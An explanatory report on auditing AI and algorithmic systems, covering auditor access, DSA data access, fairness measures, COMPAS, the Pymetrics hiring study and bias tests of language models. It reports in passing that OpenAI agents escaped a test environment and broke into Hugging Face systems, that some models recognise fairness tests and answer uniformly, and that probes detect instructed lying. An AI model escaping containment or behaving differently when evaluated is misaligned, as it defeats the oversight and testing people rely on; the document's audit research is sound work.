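Arguments about access often ignore the auditor's other resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied model access together with the number of queries and the auditor's computing power to find out when more of one could make up for less of another.

The auditor in their experiments is a small neural network called a *probe*. It receives whatever information the auditor can get from the model under audit and estimates the answer. Computing power here means the size of the probe, measured by its *parameters*, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. The method has five steps:

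1. Choose what the auditor should find out, and how to score the answer.
2. Choose the levels of access, numbers of queries and probe sizes to compare.
3. For each combination, train a probe on examples with known answers and test it on examples it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this with different probe designs and random starting points, and keep the best result.
5. Draw lines joining the combinations that do equally well, like the contour lines on a map.

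If one of these lines connects high access and few queries to low access and many queries, the auditor can make do with less access by running more queries, without losing accuracy.

In the *fairness task*, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on invented data with five input features, including group membership. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. The probe had between about 500 and 200,000 parameters and received 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries for each estimate, half from each group. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the activations in the model's three hidden layers, the stages of calculation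 between input and output.

The researchers measured the average error in the estimated gap. For example, if the true gap is 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.25, the error is 0.05. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

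This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The main difficulty in measuring it is chance. If half of each group gets a yes, the standard error of a directly measured gap is √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5 with four queries (two per group) and √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1 with 100 (50 per group). Seeing the model's internal values for the same four people does little to reduce this error.

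The benefit of computing power may not carry over to real audits. An auditor can calculate the gap between two averages on a pocket calculator, whereas the probe had to learn to estimate it from examples. The smallest probes also had layers only one or two units wide when handling 100 queries, so they were bound to do badly.

The results were very different in the *manipulation task*, where the probe was used to detect whether the developer had reported the model's actual response to a query. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They scored the probe by how often it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

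With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The probe therefore needed more than the predictions to improve, but even full access raised its average to only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, and increasing the probe's size helped much only when it was very small.

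The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to detect when a model was lying to the user because it was instructed to. With 3,000 conversations to learn from but no access to the hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 after learning from 100 conversations and 0.98 after learning from 3,000, and access to deeper layers barely improved the results.

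But the probe was much worse at detecting kinds of lies it had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned patterns specific to the lies in its training data. An auditor with white-box access could therefore overtrust a detector that has only been tested on the kinds of lies it was trained on.

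A regulator can't work out from these experiments exactly how much access to require. The fairness and manipulation tasks used synthetic data and models far smaller than most commercial systems. The researchers could train and score their probes only because they knew the true answers, which a real auditor doesn't know. They also didn't vary access to training data, documents or logs. An auditor with a better method might learn more from the same resources.

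The results could still help an auditor negotiate access. If a company refuses to reveal its model's internals but offers many more queries, an auditor measuring a gap between groups should probably accept, unless the auditor doubts that the reported responses are genuine.

### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so even a long test can miss a rare failure. Outputs also don't reveal which part of a system caused a problem. For example, a chatbot may seem safe because a separate filter blocks its harmful replies, and the auditor can't test the model without the filter.

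Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor trying to rule this out can only collect conversations in which it doesn't happen, and the next conversation might be different. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess from the chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence, though not proof, since the classifiers may be too weak.

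Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that would be hard to find by querying the model. Researchers have found hateful and abusive material in widely used training datasets, for instance. If an auditor knew that a developer had trained its system on judgements from an unrepresentative group of people, they would know which biases to look for.

These arguments are compatible with the fairness experiment's result. An auditor can calculate an average, such as a selection rate, from outputs, but usually needs more access to explain the result or rule out a rare failure. Casper and colleagues' case is therefore strongest for general-purpose models, which accept almost any input, and weaker for a tool that only approves or rejects loan applications.

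Even an average can be hard to judge when it is close to a legal limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed an audit that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide whether a gap between groups exceeds the permitted size (*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*). When the gap was close to the limit, the audit often ran out of queries without reaching a conclusion. Suppose a rule allows a gap of 10 percentage points and selection rates are near 50%. An auditor would need just under 200 people per group to show that a 20-point gap exceeds the limit, but about 19,000 per group to show the same for an 11-point gap.

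Seeing scores instead of decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped little near the limit. Scores also measure something slightly different from decisions. If everyone with at least 70 points gets an interview, men who all score 90 and women who all score 75 have the same selection rate, despite the 15-point gap.

### Why developers refuse and what they could offer

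Companies resist giving access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can let people extract training data or build a cheaper imitation of a model. Leaked weights could also let others misuse the model. These concerns are legitimate, but a company can also use them to avoid scrutiny. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told European lawmakers in 2021, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code.

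Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors more access without giving them a copy of the model. One is a remote connection that lets auditors run white-box tests but not copy the weights. Another is to give them a mock model and mock data, so that they can write tests for the developer to run on the real ones. The auditors would still need some way to confirm that the developer had run those tests on the real model and data.

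Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices to reduce the risk of leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both standard in financial auditing, would reduce the risk further. The developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors.

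Auditors can work on site and still have limited access. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Such limits protect the company's secrets but also let it decide much of what the public learns. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had and who set the limits.

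### Checking evidence from the auditee

An auditee can supply evidence that doesn't reflect the system in use, by mistake or on purpose. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the first audits under the Digital Services Act were poorly equipped to deal with this. They examined reports from late 2024 on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading records, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out a procedure. These methods suit an accounting control that will probably work the same way tomorrow, but a social media feed changes with each user's behaviour.

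An audit that relies on the platform's own description of its system can also become circular. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provided explanations would have missed that these were false.

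There are several ways for an auditor to check the evidence:

- Choose the test inputs independently and keep them confidential until the test.
- Record which version of the system answered each query, and check the logs to see whether customers use the same version.
- Submit some of the same inputs through the public product and compare the answers.
- Draw a sample from the complete records instead of accepting one that the auditee has prepared.
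- Recalculate the main results from the raw data.
- Ask customers or users whether the results match their experience.

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding simulated users. For example, European law forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. To test compliance, an auditor could set up accounts for simulated teenagers with different interests and check whether the advertisements match those interests. If the auditor can't verify a piece of evidence, the auditor should say so in the report and not base a positive conclusion on it.

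### Auditing without permission

Outsiders often have to work without the company's cooperation, but they can use *simulated accounts* in matched pairs, like the testers that fair-housing groups sent to landlords. On a video site, for example, two accounts might watch the same videos and differ only in their stated sex. Even identical accounts rarely get identical feeds, so the auditor needs several of each kind to measure how much feeds normally vary. Solarova and colleagues note that seemingly minor choices, such as the length of each session, can change the conclusion.

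A simulated account may not behave much like a person. With *donated data*, the auditor studies what real people saw. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feeds, or request a copy of their data from the company and pass it on. This can reveal years of use, but volunteers may differ from other users, and their feeds contain posts by people who never agreed to take part. The two methods work well together. If donated data show that teenage girls see many videos about dieting, the auditor can use simulated accounts to test whether the site recommends those videos because of the user's sex.

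Both methods are risky because a company may close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of its terms of use. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had used a browser extension to collect political advertisements shown to volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had studied hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small organisation can struggle to pay for its defence even if it wins.

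Auditors may also face prosecution. In the United States, researchers including Christian Sandvig and Christo Wilson went to court because they feared being charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for testing job sites with fake profiles. A federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a site's terms of use was not in itself a crime under that act, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts or prevent civil claims. In Europe, auditors who collect posts by identifiable people must comply with data protection law. They should take legal advice before they start, and collect no more personal data than they need.

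### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) explains that it has become less common for platforms to give researchers data voluntarily: X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU a legal route to data from very large platforms and search engines. It doesn't cover most hiring tools or credit models. The list of covered services has grown, though, and the European Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

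For publicly accessible data, researchers apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, according to which platforms handle these applications very differently and dispute which data count as public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the act.

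Researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data under Article 40(4). The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, and for most platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data, that the project concerns systemic risks or the measures against them, and that they will publish the results free of charge. Journalists without a post at a research organisation therefore can't use this route. If the regulator approves an application, the platform can still ask for changes, enter mediation or challenge the decision, according to the law firm Matheson.

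The process opened in October 2025, and the first applicants found it difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because the supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The request also gave too little detail about data security, commercial independence, the need for the data and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat the application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

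In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reports a Commission official's statement that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 but none had obtained any data. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any request for non-public data. She recommended combining Article 40 requests with donated data and automated collection from websites.

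Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission does not require these to be complete, and Weller described the existing ones as superficial. Even successful applicants may be unable to share the data outside their research team, which would make it hard for other researchers to check the findings.

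## Measuring differences between groups

An auditor who can see a system's decisions and knows which groups to compare must still choose a measure. For a credit model, the auditor could compare selection rates or error rates for men and women, check whether men and women with the same score are equally likely to repay, or test whether a particular woman would have received a different decision if she had appeared to be a man.

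### Four questions and their measures

In the table, D = 1 means the system makes a positive prediction, such as "will repay", and Y = 1 means the person actually repays. G is the person's group. For the first three measures, the auditor calculates the quantity for each group and compares the results.

| Measure | Quantity | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(D = 1, given G) | Do the groups get the outcome equally often? | Decisions and group membership |
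| Error rates | False positive rate: P(D = 1, given Y = 0 and G). Miss rate: P(D = 0, given Y = 1 and G) | Do mistakes fall equally on each group? | The same, plus what really happened |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1, given score and G) | Does the same score mean the same thing for each group? | Scores, group membership and what really happened |
| Paired test | Average of D(x, group a) − D(x, group b) | Does the answer change when only the apparent group changes? | Permission or means to submit altered cases |

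Error rates and calibration are hard to measure in lending and hiring, because lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, and employers never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have done the job well. This is one reason auditors of hiring tools rely heavily on selection rates.

Two measures of the difference between groups can give very different results for the same model. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained several models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and constrained one of them to predict earnings above that level equally often for men and women. On one dataset, the two rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the model correctly identified one sex 32 percentage points more often than the other.

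### Why the measures conflict

A better model would not necessarily remove such conflicts. Consider a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. In a group of N people, a share p will reoffend, which is the group's *base rate*. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. Its *precision*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

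FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with about 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 0.47. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them and 140 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 0.20. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

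If the developer equalises the false positive rates, the precision or the miss rates will differ between the groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even with perfect predictions, the selection rates would differ, because the tool would flag half of one group and 30% of the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, after a public argument about COMPAS, a product that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked their records over the next two years. Among those with no new recorded offence, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants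 and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had reoffended. Northpointe and ProPublica had both calculated correctly. The recorded base rates were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, and putting these figures into the formula reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates almost exactly.

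The base rates themselves may be wrong, because the records show whether the police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another offence. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rate for Black defendants is too high, and this error affects every measure that uses it.

An auditor should therefore choose the measure based on what harm a mistake does and who suffers it. If a high score keeps people in jail before trial, the false positive rate matters most, because a false positive can take away someone's freedom. If the score decides who gets a place on a drug treatment programme, the greater harm may be to the people it misses. A judge who reads the score as a probability needs it to be calibrated.

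The measure and the largest acceptable gap, like the list of groups, should be in writing before testing starts, so that neither the auditee nor a hostile auditor can pick whichever measure gives the answer they want. Publishing the other measures is still useful, as long as readers know which one decides the result.

### How pooling hides disparities

The auditor also has to decide which decisions to count together. Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

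| | Selected from group X | Selected from group Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for X |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for Y |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled selection rates are equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling would hide the disparity there too, and the vendor's record in warehouse hiring doesn't help someone rejected for a finance job.

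Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer accepts 10% of applicants for one job and 50% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of 100 people from group X apply for the competitive job, 80 of 100 from group Y apply for the easier one, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the employer will select 18 people from X and 42 from Y. The pooled impact ratio is 0.43, although both groups have the same acceptance rate within each job.

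### The Stanford study of hiring algorithms

Pooling had concealed disparities in the software of Pymetrics, whose game-based tests Christo Wilson's team audited. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted through Pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics provided the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

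To build a model for a client, Pymetrics compared how its games were played by at least 50 current employees in the role and by random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the software recommended those above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people the software had not recommended.

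About 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the researchers used only these answers. They tested each position with at least 30 such applicants. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions.

With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, well above the threshold, and an earlier analysis by Pymetrics had also found nothing of concern. The results for separate positions were much worse, as these shares of positions with an adverse impact show:

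| Type of job | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 14.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Business and finance | 13.9% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% | 11.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal | 18.2% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
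| Other | 0% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Not recorded | 10.4% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All positions | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Some rows are based on very few positions. The 25% for Black applicants in architecture and engineering, for example, is two positions out of eight. More than half of all the positions tested had no recorded job type.

The affected positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, so testing before release evidently could not replace measuring outcomes for real applicants.

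Bommasani and colleagues also looked at people the software rejected every time. Of all the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each rejection had been independent of the others, the figure would have been roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, although that is only about 20 people. The researchers' estimate, which accounts for each position's rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rate for every number of applications.

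One reason is that employers sometimes shared a model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company. Rejection by one of these companies guaranteed rejection by any other that used the same model, but few people applied to two such companies. More often, Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and similar models scored the same results similarly.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict, so the researchers suggest that the excess at Pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But the economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and someone poorly suited to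 many jobs would face repeated rejection even from employers who decided independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

They did find evidence that everyone was suitable for something. They had Pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

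### Following candidates through the whole process

The Pymetrics data end with the recommendation, so they don't show whom employers hired. The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency covered more of the process, which Galdón-Clavell divided into seven stages. The agency receives a vacancy and assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms, searches the TalentClue platform, receives a set of profiles and picks a shortlist. The employer then chooses from the shortlist.

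Small disadvantages can accumulate over a process with several stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

Overall hiring figures for men and women looked equal, but the gap in shortlisting rates varied by job. For vacancies paying less than €15,000 a year, the agency shortlisted women and men about equally often. For those paying between €15,000 and €24,000, it shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than men's, with a gap in the same direction in 15 of 20 sectors.

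Comparing successive stages showed where some of the differences arose. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. An auditor who tested only the platform's search results could have missed this drop. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points between the same two stages.

The audit could not establish who or what caused these gaps. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, which profiles the search left out or why analysts rejected profiles that it returned. TalentClue's ranking method was secret, and the data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience. The agency didn't systematically collect results from employers, so even the apparent equality in hiring is uncertain.

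Some figures for smaller groups are also hard to accept. Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but she puts that group at 242 people, so a single person would be 0.4% of it. She describes the findings on country of origin as indicative only.

The most useful lesson for a deployer may be to keep good records. If the agency had saved each search and a short reason for each rejection, an auditor could have rerun the searches without the age filter or compared analysts who handled similar vacancies.

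### Correspondence experiments on language models

A *correspondence experiment* avoids the problem of unknown qualifications by sending out applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés. The method suits audits of language models, which can read and score whole applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried it on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district.

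They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios. The results depended on the cut-off. If only a score of 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and if 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. These ratios could not show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

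The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns, titles and colleges. They checked that models could usually recognise the intended group, and tested eight models. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. Neither rewording the instructions nor moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia made much difference.

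All eight models are now old, and results have varied between model generations. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications, with a typically Black name on one and a typically white name on the other. Only pairs that received different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

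Some 2026 models show no detectable gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or between the sexes remained significant after correction. An application's position in a list had an effect at least comparable to that of any group, and the first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

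These models also seemed to detect when they were being tested. When given four applications that were identical except for the names, they ranked all four equally every time, and when asked about the purpose, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also varied the quality of the applications, so that no single request looked like a test. An auditor who gives a model obviously matched applications side by side may learn only that the model can detect such a test.

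Adding realistic details to a test can change the differences it measures. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates between groups after adding details such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias had worked in artificial tests but failed in these conditions.

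The way an auditor signals a user's group can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice, indicating the user's race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some of these signals and white users with others. A dialect changes the wording of the question as well as the user's apparent race, so the model may be responding to the wording.

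Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated the effect of a candidate's name, title and pronouns from the effect of gendered descriptions. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, changing the name, title and pronouns to match. They also added descriptions such as "technical lead" to the male versions and "people manager" to the female ones. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. When both versions had the same descriptions, about a third to three-fifths of the gap remained in the cases where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, and the researchers attributed the rest to the descriptions.

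The auditor also needs to know how often a model changes its answer when the same request is repeated. If 10% of its answers change on repetition, then a change in 10% of them after a change of name is not evidence of bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this instability in models that recommended treatment for patients in pain. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction. The choice of model and settings had a far larger effect. Depending on that choice, the same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups in opioid decisions, so its lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the models treated the groups alike.

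An auditor of a hiring model should therefore use many names for each group and more than one kind of signal, repeat some requests unchanged, and test the exact model, settings and instructions that the employer uses. Planting a known bias in some of the results also helps the auditor check that the analysis can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 standard deviations, and their analysis measured it as 0.48. They also found a mistake in one of their own checks, where Black applicants seemed to do much worse only because the Black names had ended up on weaker applications.

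Even a well-run experiment tests only the signals the auditor changes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left. A tool that ignored names but penalised applicants for mentioning a women's sports team or using a particular dialect would pass a test that changed only the name.

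### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Auditors often have to pay for queries or work within a limit, so they shouldn't run 4,000 if 200 would be enough. But they can't run an ordinary significance test after every query and stop at the first significant result, because each extra test raises the overall chance of a false alarm. *Sequential testing* uses rules that account for this repeated testing.

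In the method of Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the auditor sets the largest permitted gap and updates a running score after each query:

Λ = log (best likelihood with a gap above the limit / best likelihood with a gap within the limit)

Each likelihood is the probability of the results so far, calculated with the pair of selection rates that fits them best. The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises to log((1 − β)/α) and compliance if it falls to log(β/(1 − α)), where α is the intended risk of a false accusation and β is the intended risk of missing a violation. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the auditor reports a violation once the likelihood for a violation is 16 times the likelihood for compliance, and reports compliance once the likelihood for compliance is 4.75 times the likelihood for a violation. The method doesn't guarantee that the actual risks will match α and β exactly.

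The researchers tested the method with a permitted gap of 5 percentage points. When the true gap in selection rates was 17 points, the audit found the violation in all 20 runs, after an average of 191 queries. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,350 queries on average, found the violation in 15 runs and was inconclusive in the other five. It did worst on a 7.5-point gap in miss rates, where it found the violation in only four of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the rest. An audit that used every available query got the right answer each time. An auditor who runs out of queries should therefore report an inconclusive result, not a pass.

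*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses a different rule, in which an imaginary gambler bets that the system is unfair. In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1 and the auditor repeatedly submits one man's application and one woman's, both chosen at random. The gambler's money grows by half if the system approves only the man, shrinks by half if it approves only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. When both sexes have the same selection rate, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the money reaches $20, which takes eight results in the man's favour if there are none in the woman's.

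### Cause, legality and usefulness

Even a precisely measured gap has many possible causes. Women may get fewer interviews because of the jobs they apply for, the search terms an analyst chose or something the model learned from past hiring. The auditor can compare people with similar qualifications, but must decide which qualifications are relevant to the job. A model can also be biased without producing a gap. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two biases cancel out in the selection rates. Individual members of the group can still lose out.

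An auditor also can't tell from a gap alone whether an employer has broken the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no evidence on whether the games measured what each job required or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so they could identify positions worth investigating but not determine which involved unlawful discrimination.

Equality between groups also does not show that a tool is worth using. A lottery would give every group the same selection and error rates, and changing the name on an application would not affect the odds. But the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job.

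## Checking whether users can understand and control the system

A hiring tool can select men and women at equal rates and still leave all of them unable to find out why it rejected them or to correct a mistake. *User autonomy*, a person's ability to understand, influence, refuse or contest what a system does to them, therefore needs its own tests. An auditor can divide it into five questions:

| Question | Test on a social media feed | Test on a job or loan application |
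|---|---|---|
| Does the person know about the system? | Ask users what decides which videos they see | Ask applicants whether software scored them |
| Is the explanation true? | Compare the stated reason with what the account did | Change the stated reason and resubmit the application |
| Does the control change anything? | Press the button and count what the feed shows next | Correct an error in the file and see whether the score moves |
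| Can the person refuse? | Turn personalisation off and look for traces of it | Compare matched applicants who do and don't opt out |
| Can the person contest the result? | Dispute a wrong inference, such as the user's age | Give reviewers files that contain known errors |

A company can answer most of these questions with a screenshot of a notice, a settings page or an appeals form. The tests show what happens when somebody relies on the notice, page or form.

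### Whether explanations are true

TikTok has sometimes told users why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these explanations with automated accounts. Because the researchers controlled the accounts, they could compare TikTok's reasons with what each account had done. They found that TikTok explained some recommendations by saying the user had commented on similar videos, even when the account had never commented.

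Other explanations were too general to be much use. TikTok always included reasons such as "This video is popular in your country", which may well be true but apply to everyone there, so they don't explain why a user's feed differs from her neighbour's.

An explanation can describe a user's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about why she sees a video. Suppose a platform tells a user that it recommends cooking videos because she commented on some, and she did. An auditor could test this by running two sets of accounts with the same history, having only one set comment on cooking videos, and checking whether that set then receives more of them than the other. If it doesn't, the explanation is misleading.

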